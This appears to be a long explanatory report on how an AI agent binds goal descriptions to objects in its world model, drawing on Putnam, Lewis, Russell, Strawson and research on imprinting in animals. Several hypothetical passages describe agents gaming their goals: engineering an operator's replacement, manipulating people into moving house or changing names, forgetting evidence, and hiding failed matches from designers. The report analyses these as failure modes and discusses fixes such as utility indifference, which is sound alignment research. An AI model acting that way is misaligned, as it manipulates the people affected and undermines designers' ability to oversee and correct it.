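Putnam's model-theoretic argument is meant to show that a designer could not avoid these difficulties with a much richer specification. According to the argument, even a full account of how things in the world relate to one another would not leave only one candidate for each name.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* illustrates the idea with three sentences about sprinters: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not Jamaican. A child who hears them mixes up the men's names and misunderstands "is Jamaican". In the last column, the same sentences can be about numbers.

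| Word | Intended meaning | Child's meaning | Meaning in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bolt" | Bolt | Gatlin | 3 |
| "Powell" | Powell | Bolt | 5 |
| "Gatlin" | Gatlin | Powell | 4 |
| "is Jamaican" | Bolt and Powell | Gatlin and Bolt | 3 and 5 |

All three sentences are true in every column. The child makes two mistakes that cancel out, so she would agree with every sentence even though she misunderstands every word. The same thing can happen on a larger scale. PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* gives the example of reinterpreting "cat" to apply to cherries, with matching changes to the rest of the language.

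Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, gives the general argument in these steps:

1. Take an ideal theory of the world. It is complete and consistent, agrees with every observation as far as anyone can tell, and is as simple and plausible as anyone could wish.
2. Assume that the world has infinitely many parts, and that the theory correctly says so.
3. By a theorem of logic, there is a mathematical structure that makes the theory true and has exactly as many elements as the world has parts.
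4. Pair each element of that structure with one part of the world, and let the theory's words stand for the parts paired with the elements they stood for before.
5. The theory is now true of the world under this assignment of meanings. The assignment also agrees with all the observations, because the theory does.
6. If the only requirements on meaning are that the theory fit the observations and come out true, nothing makes any other assignment the intended one.

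Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to say that an ideal theory might still be false. Lewis points out that the argument works for any consistent theory, ideal or not, as long as the world has enough parts.

Suppose a robot's designers specify two things, A and B, entirely by how they behave. A has a good and a bad condition and usually stays in the same one from day to day. B sometimes visits, and A is more likely to be in good condition afterwards. Smith and his doctor fit this specification, but so do the boiler and the plumber. Adding that A eats breakfast would exclude the boiler only if "eats breakfast" already has a fixed meaning. If the phrase can stand for any property, it can stand for one that the boiler has. The designers do have some fixed points, since they know which wires come from the camera. Putnam's argument allows for these fixed points, because his strange assignments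 agree with the observations and differ only elsewhere.

The obvious reply is that causes connect words to things. Putnam answers that the word "causes" needs a referent as much as "cat" does, so a causal theory only adds more sentences to reinterpret. Lewis thinks this misreads the causal requirement, which is that words must actually have certain causal connections to their referents, not merely that a sentence about such connections must come out true. In the robot's case, light from Smith reaches the camera whatever anyone means by "light" or "causes".

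Lewis's own solution is that some candidates are better referents than others because they are more natural. He credits the idea to G. H. Merrill, who had proposed it as a reply realists could give, though he was not a realist himself. Most collections of things in the world are arbitrary, and only a few group together things that are really alike. Lewis gives the example of an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. We can refer to this object, but it is a poor candidate for the meaning of an ordinary word. The best interpretation strikes the best balance between making the theory true and choosing natural referents. Lewis thinks the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these must be.

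Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen (1997) says it commits Lewis to the view that classes really exist and that the world itself divides them into natural and arbitrary ones. *Lewis on magnetism* cautions against treating Lewis's paper as mainly a theory of what individual words refer to, and says Lewis wanted to refute the claim that our total theory cannot be false. Putnam himself did not believe that words are so indeterminate. He used the absurdity of that conclusion against his opponents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* reports that he had rejected the argument by 2015.

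Lewis's idea is useful to designers because it gives a robot a reason to reject a target such as "Smith on weekdays and the boiler at weekends". Hibbard's preference for short programs resembles it. Lewis's idea helps much less with the mistakes that seem most likely in practice, because Smith's brother is as natural an object as Smith, and a medical record or a photograph isn't an arbitrary jumble either. Lewis says of Quine's example that a rabbit's parts and stages seem only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all. Researchers have also tried to define natural concepts mathematically, as natural latents, in the hope that different learners would form the same ones.

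### When several things match

Lewis says that when two candidates fit a description equally well, the name refers equally to both. This is tolerable in conversation, but a robot has to act. It could treat the ambiguity as ordinary uncertainty and give each candidate a probability of 0.5. Suppose "John Smith" matches two sick men equally well and the robot has one course of medicine. The table gives invented probabilities that each man will recover.

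| Action | First man | Second man | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it all to the first man | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Give it all to the second man | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Divide it between them | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The robot will divide the medicine, which is not the best action for either man. If it asked the designers which man they meant, it could give him the full course and expect a utility of 0.9, which is 0.3 more than it expects from dividing the medicine. Arbital recommends asking over averaging for this reason, especially when the candidates call for different actions. If there were enough medicine for both men, the robot could treat both and would not need to ask.

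To ask the designers, the robot has to know who they are. Arbital suggests specifying the programmers as the agents that caused the AI's code, but this specification also needs binding and might fail in the same ways. A reader's comment on the same page argues that the problem is easier than this makes it look, because whatever process first taught the AI what a programmer is could keep adjusting that knowledge as the AI learns more, and nobody would have to attach the word to a part of the model by hand. This is plausible for a system that has learned language well, but the process would still have to learn the right thing from its examples.

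### Individuals, roles and kinds

A description can match an object perfectly and still be the wrong sort of match, because a goal can be about an individual, a role or a kind. A goal about an individual stays with the same person or thing however much it changes. A goal about a role, such as "the tenant of 12 Mill Lane", concerns whoever fills it at the time. A goal about a kind concerns everything of that kind, such as all people or all diamonds. Children have to learn the same differences, since "Anna", "the doctor" and "a person" can all apply to one woman.

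Suppose a factory robot has the goal of obeying the operator. Ana is the operator when the robot starts work, and after ten days the company replaces her with Ben. Both are trained operators.

| What "the operator" was bound to | Whom the robot obeys at first | Whom it obeys after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The individual, Ana | Ana | Ana |
| The role of current operator | Ana | Ben |
| The kind, trained operators | Ana and Ben | Ana and Ben |

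The designers presumably wanted the role. But if they gave all their examples while Ana was in charge, and Ben never gave an order, the examples fit each row equally well. They also fit "the person at the control desk", which would let an intruder take over by sitting there. The designers need examples where these descriptions pick out different people, such as an order from a former operator that the robot should refuse. A causal specification might not help either. If "the operator" meant the person whose orders shaped the robot's training, it would still mean Ana after she left.

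Philosophers describe a related difference in terms of rigidity. A rigid name picks out the same individual in every imagined situation, even one in which that individual no longer fits the original description. Lewis allows a description to be made rigid, so that it keeps referring to whatever it first picked out. An agent that plans can either identify the operator once, at the start, or do so again in each future it considers.

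If the robot works out afresh in each possible future who its operator is, it can have a motive to influence who gets the job. Suppose its daily utility is the share of the operator's orders that it carries out, and it can carry out 80% of Ana's orders but 95% of Ben's, because his are easier. It would then gain 0.15 a day by getting Ben to replace Ana. Arbital lists showing that an agent has no motive to influence what its goal gets matched to as an open task. Everitt and colleagues suggest one approach with their diamond-collecting agent, which planned as if its reward function would never change. Similarly, the robot could plan as if Ana would stay in the job, but obey Ben once the company had appointed him. It would then see no benefit in having Ana replaced.

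When a goal refers to a kind of object, it can be unclear what belongs to that kind. One example on Arbital is an agent that wants diamonds and must decide whether to count those made of carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The site compares this to whether a chimpanzee is enough like a person for people to care about it in the same way. Even clear facts about neutrons or brains do not settle what should count. The Twin Earth thought experiment raises the same question about water. A robot told to supply "the clear liquid that fills rivers" could use the liquid from either planet, but one told to supply "the same stuff as this sample" from Earth could use only Earth's.

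The differences between the types of goal are clearer if John Smith has a perfect duplicate. Suppose a machine makes one overnight, with the same body and memories, and both men are in the kitchen in the morning. Any description of Smith's appearance, character or memories now fits both men. The causal specification still picks out the original, because only he was in front of the camera when last year's photographs were taken. The labelled examples don't distinguish between the men, because none of them includes a duplicate.

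If the goal is about Smith as an individual, it is still well defined, but the robot may not know which man is Smith. A robot that watched all night can keep track of them. If it looks away and the men may have changed places, it has to give each a probability of 0.5 of being Smith. This is uncertainty about a fact, and a record of the men's movements could settle it. Such a record would not help if the goal were based only on a description, because both men fit the description. A goal about the tenant of 12 Mill Lane depends on who holds the lease, and a goal about people's health now covers one more person.

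The choice matters most if the original falls ill. If the robot's goal is for some man matching Smith's description to be healthy, the healthy duplicate already satisfies it, so the robot has no reason to call a doctor for the man in the photographs.

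## What an agent does when nothing in its model fits the description

The robot could search its whole model and find nobody who fits the description of John Smith. Hibbard says only briefly that the agent "may fail" or may keep learning in the hope of finding a match. He doesn't say what number the utility function should return when the matching algorithm finds nothing. Designers have to choose a number or some other response, and most of the obvious choices give the agent a motive to do something the designers didn't want.

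### Why a match can fail

Suppose the robot has spent some weeks in town and has found no match for "John Smith, the former postman at 12 Mill Lane". Smith may not exist, and a clerk may have added him to the town register by mistake. Or he may exist, but the robot's model has no structure for him. He could be spending the winter in Spain, so nothing the robot has seen depends on him. He could also walk past the robot every morning, if its network predicts what passers-by will do without representing each one separately. The matching algorithm gives the same result in all these cases, so the robot will usually be unsure whether Smith is missing from the world or only from its model.

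Searching gives the robot some evidence about whether Smith exists. In a made-up example, the robot starts out 90% sure that he does, and each day of searching has a 20% chance of finding him if he exists.

| Days of searching without success | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that Smith exists | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The probability keeps falling but never reaches zero, so an agent that keeps learning in the hope of a match needs a rule for when to give up. Suppose that finding Smith would raise the robot's utility by 0.6 and that each day of searching lowers it by 0.01. Another day is worthwhile if the probability that he exists, multiplied by 0.2 × 0.6, is more than 0.01. That requires a probability above about 0.083, so the robot gives up after 21 days. But if Smith is in Spain, the robot is wrong to assume that a day of searching the town has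 a 20% chance of finding him, and that mistake alone would make it almost certain that he doesn't exist.

Hibbard suggests that an agent can judge whether it has learned enough by checking how accurately its model predicts. If the predictions are poor, the robot has reason to think it found no match because its model is inadequate. Good predictions are less informative, since a model can predict the street very well without containing a man who is abroad. Hibbard also allows an agent to alternate between its real utility function and a training one that rewards learning. But a robot that looked for Smith during its training periods would not care about anyone's health while looking.

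### The present King of France

Philosophers have long argued about sentences that describe something nonexistent. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, considered the sentence "the present King of France is bald". France had no king at the time, and he pointed out that the king would not appear in a list of all the things that are bald or in a list of all the things that aren't.

On Russell's analysis, "The present King of France is bald" means that exactly one thing is now King of France and that this thing is bald. The sentence is false because France has no king. "The present King of France is not bald" is also false if it means that there is exactly one king and he has hair, but it is true if it means only that the first sentence is untrue.

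Hibbard's example of a goal was a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. On Russell's analysis, "John Smith is healthy" is false if nobody fits the description, so the utility is 0. Suppose the designers had instead written "0 when John Smith is ill, and 1 otherwise". The two rules agree if John Smith exists and is either healthy or ill. But "John Smith is ill" is also false if no such person exists, so the second rule gives a utility of 1 and makes his absence the best possible outcome instead of the worst.

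P. F. Strawson rejected Russell's analysis in 1950. As *Strawson on Referring* explains, he held that a speaker who says something about the King of France takes it for granted that there is one. If there isn't, the speaker fails to refer to anyone, and the question of whether the sentence is true or false doesn't arise. Tensmeyer reports in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work* that Russell replied that whether to call such sentences false was "purely a verbal question".

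An agent's calculations depend on whether a statement about someone who doesn't exist is false or neither true nor false. If "John Smith is healthy" is neither when Smith doesn't exist, an agent whose goal is Smith's health can't assign that outcome a utility, and one such outcome leaves an action's expected utility undefined. A robot with this goal that was 99% sure Smith existed still couldn't compare waiting with calling a doctor.

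If the designers try to repair this by averaging only over the outcomes in which somebody matches, the robot can raise its average by ensuring that nobody matches in the bad outcomes. Suppose Smith has a 0.6 chance of being healthy. The robot arranges that, if he falls ill, he will give up his house and move into a nursing home, so that he is no longer "at 12 Mill Lane". The average then includes only outcomes in which he is healthy, so it rises from 0.6 to 1, although Smith is no more likely to be healthy than before.

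Strawson's view also seems wrong for some sentences. PhilPapers' *presuppositional account of descriptions* gives the example "The King of France is sitting in that chair". Most people would call this false if they could see that the chair was empty. Similarly, a robot with the goal of keeping John Smith out of the kitchen can see that it has succeeded whenever the kitchen is empty, whether or not he exists. The missing referent is a problem for a goal about Smith's health because the robot can't make a similar check.

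Russell also discussed Gottlob Frege's proposal to assign a referent by convention to phrases that describe nothing. "The King of France" would stand for the empty class, and "the only son" of a man with ten sons would stand for the class of all ten. Russell accepted that this might cause no errors in logic but called it "plainly artificial". But an agent could act on such a convention. If the matching algorithm returned the first person in the robot's memory whenever it found no match, the robot would devote itself to that person's health.

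### A near-enough fit

People often describe real things slightly wrongly, so an agent that demanded a perfect fit would miss many things that exist. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, dealt with this problem for the new words that scientific theories introduce. His basic rule is that these words name the only set of things that makes the theory true. If no set does, the words name nothing. In 1970 he said the same for cases where several sets make the theory true, but he had relaxed his view of those cases by 1984.

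Lewis then softened the rule for theories that are only slightly wrong. The terms in such a theory might name whatever comes nearest to fitting, "if it comes near enough". He suggested treating the theory as if it had made a slightly weaker claim, which the nearest candidate satisfies.

Lewis's example of a theory that doesn't come near enough is phlogiston theory. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that anything that burns contains phlogiston and releases it into the air. They thought a candle goes out in a sealed jar because the air has absorbed as much phlogiston as it can hold. In fact, burning uses up oxygen from the air. Lewis says the theory "comes nowhere near being realized", so people are right to say there is no such thing as phlogiston.

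An agent that always took the nearest match could do great harm. Suppose the chemists had built a robot to put out fires by filling the air around them with phlogiston. The robot learns an accurate model of chemistry and searches it for whatever best fits the description of phlogiston. Oxygen might well come closest, because it is also an invisible substance that passes between the air and whatever is burning, though in the opposite direction. The robot would then pump oxygen onto the fire and make it burn faster.

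The robot needs a limit on how bad a fit it will accept, but the right limit is hard to find. Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, considers how wrong our everyday beliefs about colours could be before we should say that colours don't exist. He thinks a physical property of surfaces could deserve the name "red" without fitting all our beliefs about red, but not if it disappeared whenever nobody was looking. He admits that we have no sharp way to tell which beliefs are non-negotiable, and he expects the vagueness to be harmless within limits. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, says the main puzzle about defining a term by a set of assumptions is that nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong in the definition. He too thinks this imprecision doesn't usually matter, because it is usually still clear what the term refers to.

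An agent that counts how many details fit a description can still settle on the wrong object. Suppose the designers describe Smith as a tall, grey-haired former postman at 12 Mill Lane, but he worked in a bank. He fits three of the four details, so a robot that accepted three would correctly settle on him. Smith then emigrates, and the next tenant is a tall, grey-haired former teacher, who also fits three. Requiring all four would rule out the new tenant, but it would also have ruled out Smith. The designers would have to say which details were essential, and they may not have thought about it. Animals face a similar difficulty. A gosling that hatches with no goose nearby may follow a person as if that person were its mother.

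Lewis notes that a stronger theory, like a longer description of Smith, is less likely to fit several things and more likely to fit nothing. Hibbard expects designers to be able to write specifications "flexible enough" to match their targets, but making a specification more flexible also makes it match more of the wrong candidates.

### Stopping, or scoring a fixed default

The designers might want the robot to stop when it finds no match, but they would need to write this as a separate instruction. If they only gave every outcome the same utility, all the robot's actions would be equally good and it might do anything. Stopping can also be dangerous. If further training broke an existing match while the robot was helping Smith down the stairs, it would let go of him.

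Another possibility is to give a fixed default utility to every outcome in which nobody matches. The robot can then calculate the value of any action, but the default may reward it for changing whether anybody matches. In an invented example, a healthy Smith is worth 1, an ill Smith is worth 0, and the robot expects a utility of 0.6 if somebody matches.

| Default utility | Expected utility with a match | What the robot gains by |
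|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | making the description fail (0.1) |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | neither |
| 0 | 0.6 | manufacturing a match (0.6) |

With a default of 0.7, the robot could talk Smith into moving house, so that nobody fits "at 12 Mill Lane" any more. With a default of 0, it has a good reason to keep Smith where he is, but if nobody fits, it could persuade a stranger to change his name to John Smith, work briefly as a postman and take over the house. Only a default of 0.6 leaves it indifferent to whether anyone fits.

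The default is neutral only on average, so the robot stops being indifferent if it waits until it knows whether Smith is healthy. If he is healthy, it leaves him where he is and gets 1. If he is ill, it gets him to move house and collects the default of 0.6 instead of 0. Its expected utility is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, compared with 0.6 if it does nothing in either case.

A manufactured match may also be better than the original, and then no fixed default removes both the motive to recruit a new match and the motive to make the real Smith's description fail. The robot could choose a young athlete as its new John Smith and expect him to be healthy with a probability of 0.95. The default would have to be at least 0.95 to remove the motive for recruiting him, but the robot would then gain at least 0.35 by making the real Smith's description fail.

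The robot might be able to get a generous default without changing the town. If it checks for a match using whatever model it has at the time, it could do so by forgetting Smith or avoiding evidence about him. Judging every future with its present model removes this motive, but the robot can still gain by persuading people to move house.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a more flexible correction in 2010, called utility indifference. He wanted an AI to have no reason to cause or prevent a chosen event, such as people shutting it down or changing its goal. If the event happens, the agent receives compensating utility that brings its total to what it would have expected otherwise. The compensation changes with the agent's expectations, so it doesn't have the weakness of a fixed default.

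In the Smith example, the event is the loss of the match. If the robot knows that Smith is ill and expects a utility of 0, it still gets 0 after making him move house. Its plan to make him move when he is ill now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, the same as doing nothing. A similar correction for gaining a match would make the athlete worthless to the robot.

But a correction that removes the robot's gain from manufacturing a match also removes its gain from finding a real one. The earlier calculation about when to give up the search assumed a default of 0, which made finding Smith worth 0.6. If the correction makes finding him worth nothing, even one day of searching, with its penalty of 0.01, is a waste. The robot would also have no reason to protect an existing match, so it wouldn't bother to correct a clerk who had changed Smith's address by mistake. The designers could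 reward searching separately, but they would need a way to distinguish searching for Smith from recruiting a substitute.

A default can have a strange effect even if the robot can't influence the match. Suppose its only goal is to help Smith, and it is 99.9% sure that he doesn't exist. Its actions don't affect its utility if he doesn't exist, so it bases every decision on the 0.1% chance that he does. It would keep a bed and medicine ready for him. It would behave more sensibly if it also cared about other people, because even a small benefit to a real patient would outweigh a tiny chance of helping Smith.

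### Reporting an error

The robot could report a missing match and ask what to do, instead of scoring it. The designers may be able to tell it at once that Smith is in Spain or that the clerk made a mistake, which the robot could not establish in weeks of searching. They could then give the robot a better description or withdraw the goal.

John Wentworth, who has written about the pointers problem, wants any procedure that matches the variables in one model to those in another to return an error rather than a wrong answer. He thinks such a procedure is probably possible, and he expects errors to be fairly rare if different learners tend to form the same concepts.

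In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski describes Wentworth's approach as treating the two models like two languages and looking for the most faithful translation. He thinks this is close to right, but warns that there may be no good translation. In that case, he thinks an AI should "gracefully fail" rather than use the best one available. He would like this behaviour to follow from the definition of the AI's target rather than from an extra rule.

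The robot still has to decide when a match is bad enough to report. Suppose that acting on the right match is worth 0.6, that acting on the wrong one is worth 0, and that asking always reveals the right match but reduces that value by 0.05. Asking is then worth 0.55, so the robot should ask unless it is at least 92% sure of its match. This rule only helps if the robot knows how unsure it is. In the earlier example of the nurse's labels, Smith's medical record fitted all 100 days perfectly, so a robot that had bound his health to the record would find nothing to report.

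Error reports can also create bad incentives. If a robot scores its future by whatever goal it will have then, and expects its designers to replace a failed goal with an easier one, it has a reason to lose track of Smith. If it scores its future by its present goal, it may hide a failed match so that the designers don't tell it to stop looking. Some form of indifference would help here too, because the robot should report the same thing whatever it expects the designers to do in response.

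### A goal about ghosts

Asking is less helpful if the people who set the goal are mistaken about what exists. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI wouldn't achieve this goal by making the person believe that the ghosts are happy, and it can't make the ghosts happy because they don't exist.

Demski admits that this doesn't look like much of a problem at first. If there are no ghosts, none of them are unhappy, and the AI can turn to something else. He therefore makes the example harder. Imagine that nearly everyone in a community tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors. They give this as their reason for being honest, for working hard and for not murdering members of their family. If they learn that there are no ghosts, they could react in several ways:

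- They could drop the explanation but keep the values, so that they still disapprove of lying and murder.
- They could drop every value that they used to explain by ghosts. They would still enjoy beauty, physical pleasure and dancing, as long as the dancing wasn't part of a ceremony, but would no longer care much about truth, family or even life.
- They could keep some of these values and drop others, perhaps by asking which ones they would have come to hold anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

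An AI that wanted to help this community should still help people to be honest after the first reaction, but it would have little reason to after the second. If people were selective, the AI would need to know what they would have valued in a history without ghosts, which nobody has observed.

The AI might be able to predict which reaction people would actually have. Demski thinks this would be enough in many cases, because people's existing beliefs and values often imply how they would respond to the news. But he then supposes that these people would not trust their own response. The news would shake them so much that they wouldn't know what was right, and they can't be sure now that whatever they eventually settled on would be good. They would want the AI to consider how they would react if they were wiser and had thought about it carefully.

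The simpler responses do badly in this case. An AI that kept searching would never find a ghost. If it used a fixed default value, its designers would have decided in advance how bad a world without ghosts is, and that value would not measure honesty or family. Choosing the nearest match might be worst. In an accurate model of the community, people's belief in ghosts probably best explains what they say about them. An AI that tied its goal to this belief would try to convince everyone that the ghosts were happy. Demski warns of the same mistake with depression. If an AI's model contained no single thing that matched the word, the AI might settle for persuading people that they were cured.

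It is fair to object that few people's values depend so heavily on one belief. Most people who stopped believing in ghosts would still protect their children, because they cared about the children all along, whatever reason they gave. They would drop a few concerns, such as leaving out food for the dead, and change little else. The objection is weaker if many more of the things people care about have no exact counterpart in an accurate model of the world. De Blanc has proposed a method that translates any goal from an old model into the terms of a new one. Even when a goal has no exact counterpart, the method would give an answer without checking whether anyone approved of it.

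Demski argues that no general rule imposed from outside should settle these cases. People have often cared about things that turned out not to exist, and they have views about better and worse ways to respond. He wants an AI to learn these views and revise the goal in a way people would endorse after reflection. Copying what people usually do wouldn't always achieve this, since someone may react to bad news in a way they later regret.

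Wentworth disagrees with Demski about whether a general method of matching models is likely to exist, but he accepts that such a method would not tell an AI what to do after an error. An AI could therefore use both proposals. Wentworth's procedure would detect that nothing in the AI's model corresponds to a ghost, and the AI would then decide what to do using what it had learned about the ways of changing their minds that people endorse.

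But "what people would endorse" is another description that the AI has to bind to something in its model. It could easily bind the phrase to what people say they endorse, or to what they would endorse after the AI had talked to them. People may also endorse different things. Two neighbours who had both believed in ghosts could reflect for years and still disagree about how much of their old way of life to keep, and someone would have to tell the AI which of them to follow.

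## How young animals and infants attach inborn drives to particular individuals

Young animals attach their drives to particular individuals, although no one tells them which to choose. A gosling soon follows one goose and ignores the rest, although its genes contain no description of that goose. Hibbard assumed that people do something similar when they bind a structure in their world model, such as the one representing their mother, to their motives, but did not say how this might work. The robot's designers face much the same difficulty, because they have to write a goal before the robot has met John Smith.

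### Inborn drives and learned concepts

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, builds a world model during the animal's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly inborn and produces hunger, fear and other drives. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes (2022) asks how learned concepts can trigger inborn drives. He imagines an acquaintance, Rita, saying something about politics that implies he is stupid. The remark should trigger an inborn drive to be liked and admired. But he learned everything he knows about Rita, politics and insults, so his genes cannot specify which neurons will represent them.

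Learning alone doesn't explain the connection between the remark and the drive, because learning needs a signal that shows when the connection is right. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. The brain has learned many concepts, or "symbols", and the inborn circuits need a way to respond to the right ones. He admits there might be no solution, in which case he would have to give up his view that brains learn their world models from scratch. Young birds are a simple case to study, because they evidently do connect an inborn drive to an individual they have only just met.

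### How a chick learns whom to follow

In filial imprinting, a young animal becomes attached to a particular object, usually its mother, through exposure alone. Imprinting can work through smell, as when newborn spiny mice come to prefer cinnamon or cumin after smelling it, but most of the evidence comes from visual imprinting in domestic chicks. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reports that chicks and ducklings imprint during a sensitive period in the first few days after hatching.

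Chicks begin with an inborn preference for certain sights. Researchers took apart a stuffed jungle fowl, a bird that resembles the chicken's presumed ancestor, and showed chicks its parts in various positions. The head and neck attracted them most, and later experiments narrowed this down to the arrangement of the eyes and beak. The preference is crude enough that chicks also approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, a predator. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, suggests that this may do little harm where hens outnumber predators and could lead a lost chick to another protective adult.

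The chick then learns what its own companion looks like. In a typical experiment, researchers show a chick either a rotating red box or a rotating blue cylinder, both lit from inside, and later let it choose between them. Its preference score is the percentage of its approach activity directed towards the familiar object, so 50 means no preference. Fifteen minutes of exposure produces a preference that lasts at least two days. An hour produces about the same score, but showing the chick the other object the next day then weakens the preference less. Recognising an individual bird takes longer. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed jungle fowl, chicks could tell it from another with similar plumage.

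A hen looks different from the side and from behind, so the chick also has to learn that the two views belong together. In one experiment, chicks could press a pedal to see a red or a yellow object. After 15 minutes with one colour, they pressed to see the other, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. A brief liking for slight novelty might lead a chick to look at its mother from new angles. Chicks that saw side and back views of a hen in quick alternation later took longer to learn to tell the views apart than chicks that saw them at long intervals. The quick alternation seems to have led the chicks to group the views as one thing. A drive tied to that grouping would apply to the hen from any angle.

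A chick's inborn and learned preferences depend on different parts of the brain. Damage to a small region of the forebrain removed the preferences chicks had learned for coloured boxes and cylinders, but only partly removed their preference for a stuffed jungle fowl. These findings support a two-process theory, in which an inborn preference draws the chick towards an animal and imprinting then attaches it to that particular animal.

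Sometimes the bird learns a kind of thing rather than an individual. Ducklings that had imprinted on two objects of the same shape later preferred a new matching pair to a mismatched one. Those that had imprinted on two objects of different shapes preferred a new mismatched pair.

### A circuit that could do this

Byrnes sketched a circuit that could produce imprinting in geese. It works in these steps:

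1. An inborn detector in the midbrain responds when the gosling sees something roughly like a mother. It cannot be very selective, since goslings will also imprint on boots and boxes.
2. A second circuit, which Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor, receives signals from the learned world model and produces a "MOMMY" score.
3. During a critical period, which he puts at 13 to 16 hours after hatching, the inborn detector trains the second circuit. Whenever the detector responds, the second circuit adjusts its connections so that whatever the gosling is seeing will produce a high score.
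4. After the critical period, the training signal always shows an error of zero, so the connections stop changing.
5. The score travels along a pathway that the genes specify. Inborn circuits turn it into a reward for looking at the object and being near it, and for planning to get near it.

The genes only have to specify the crude detector and where the score arrives, not which learned neurons will represent the mother. In this report's terms, the crude detector is the specification, and training the second circuit binds that specification to something in the world model.

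The second circuit may also learn features that have nothing to do with the mother. Suppose its score is the sum of two connection strengths, one for the mother's markings and one for grass, and the gosling sees its mother only on grass. Both connections start at 0, and each training step halves the gap between the score and 1 by strengthening both equally. The score rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and each connection approaches 0.5. Grass alone will then produce half the score of the mother on grass. During the critical period, the gosling could correct this if it saw grass without its mother and received a training signal for a low score, but afterwards the mistake is permanent.

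Byrnes offers the circuit as an exercise in thinking through such algorithms. He finds it plausible, but says he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is right. He adds that imprinting in geese may have nothing in common with bonding in human families.

His second exercise concerns young children who are happy with adults they know but afraid of strangers. An inborn detector responds to the sight, sound or smell of an adult and produces fear by default. Learned predictions of safety or affection can override this fear.

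| Meeting | What the child has learned to expect | How the child reacts | What the child learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing in particular | With fear | To expect fear with this person |
| Second | Fear | With fear at first, then calm as they play and nothing bad happens | To expect calm with this person |
| Third | Calm and play | With calm | To keep expecting calm |

This circuit attaches fear to adults in general and learns to exempt particular adults. Unlike the imprinting circuit, it never stops learning. Byrnes doesn't feel strongly that children work this way either.

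A 2023 study of mice, cited in an article in the magazine Asterisk, gives the wider theory some support. It found that a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put many specialised drives there. The finding doesn't show that Thought Assessors exist, and the article calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

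### Faces that newborns have never seen

Human babies also seem to start with a crude visual preference. *Origins of Knowledge* reports that when experimenters moved simple patterns in front of babies a few hours old, the babies followed two eye-like spots above a mouth-like spot better than they followed a blank shape or the same features scrambled or upside down. Chicks that have never seen a face show a similar preference.

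The chick experiments led Mark Johnson and John Morton to propose a two-process account of human face recognition, in which an inborn mechanism called Conspec directs the baby's attention to faces and a second mechanism called Conlern then learns what particular faces look like. Babies begin to learn about individuals very early. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that even newborns prefer their mother's face to a stranger's. The preference for simple face-like patterns fades over the first few months, and by five months babies are more attracted to moving, detailed faces.

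Researchers disagree about what is inborn. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, doubt that a preference for coarse patterns, or for top-heavy ones (those with more elements near the top), is enough on its own to explain why babies prefer face patterns. Babies and chicks distinguish upright face patterns from inverted ones that are equally coarse, and chicks show no general preference for top-heavy patterns.

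Experiments on monkeys seem to count against an inborn face detector. Monkeys raised without seeing any faces did not develop the brain areas that normally specialise in faces, and they showed no interest in faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that an inborn detector could lie elsewhere in the brain, and that such long deprivation might itself disrupt development.

They also recorded neurons in young chicks that had never seen a face. Some neurons in a higher area of the forebrain responded strongly to a face-like pattern and much less to inverted or asymmetric ones. If that area generated the response itself, the result would be hard to reconcile with the idea that such areas learn everything from scratch. But the response may have come from a deeper inborn detector, as Byrnes's theory requires. Nobody has yet located such a detector, and Kobylkov and Vallortigara think the amygdala is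 a promising place to look.

### Wrong mothers, wrong chicks and missing caregivers

A gosling that follows a box has attached its drive to the wrong object. In the 1950s, the psychologist Harry Harlow produced a similar mistake in rhesus monkeys. He separated newborns from their mothers and gave them two artificial ones, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. In one experiment with eight monkeys, the cloth figure supplied milk to four and the wire figure to the other four. Both groups spent far more time clinging to the cloth figure. If the monkeys had identified a mother only as the source of their milk, half of them would have chosen the wire figure. Soft contact seems to have mattered more than milk, and the cloth figure provided it even though it was not a mother.

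Parents can also care for the wrong young. A common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the cuckoo chick removes the other eggs or chicks, as *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls* describes. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood-Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that the cuckoo chick's begging calls stimulate a pair of reed warblers as much as the calls of a whole brood of their own would. The warblers' drive to respond to these calls usually benefits their own chicks, which normally make them, but it also leads the warblers to feed a cuckoo that provides the same cue.

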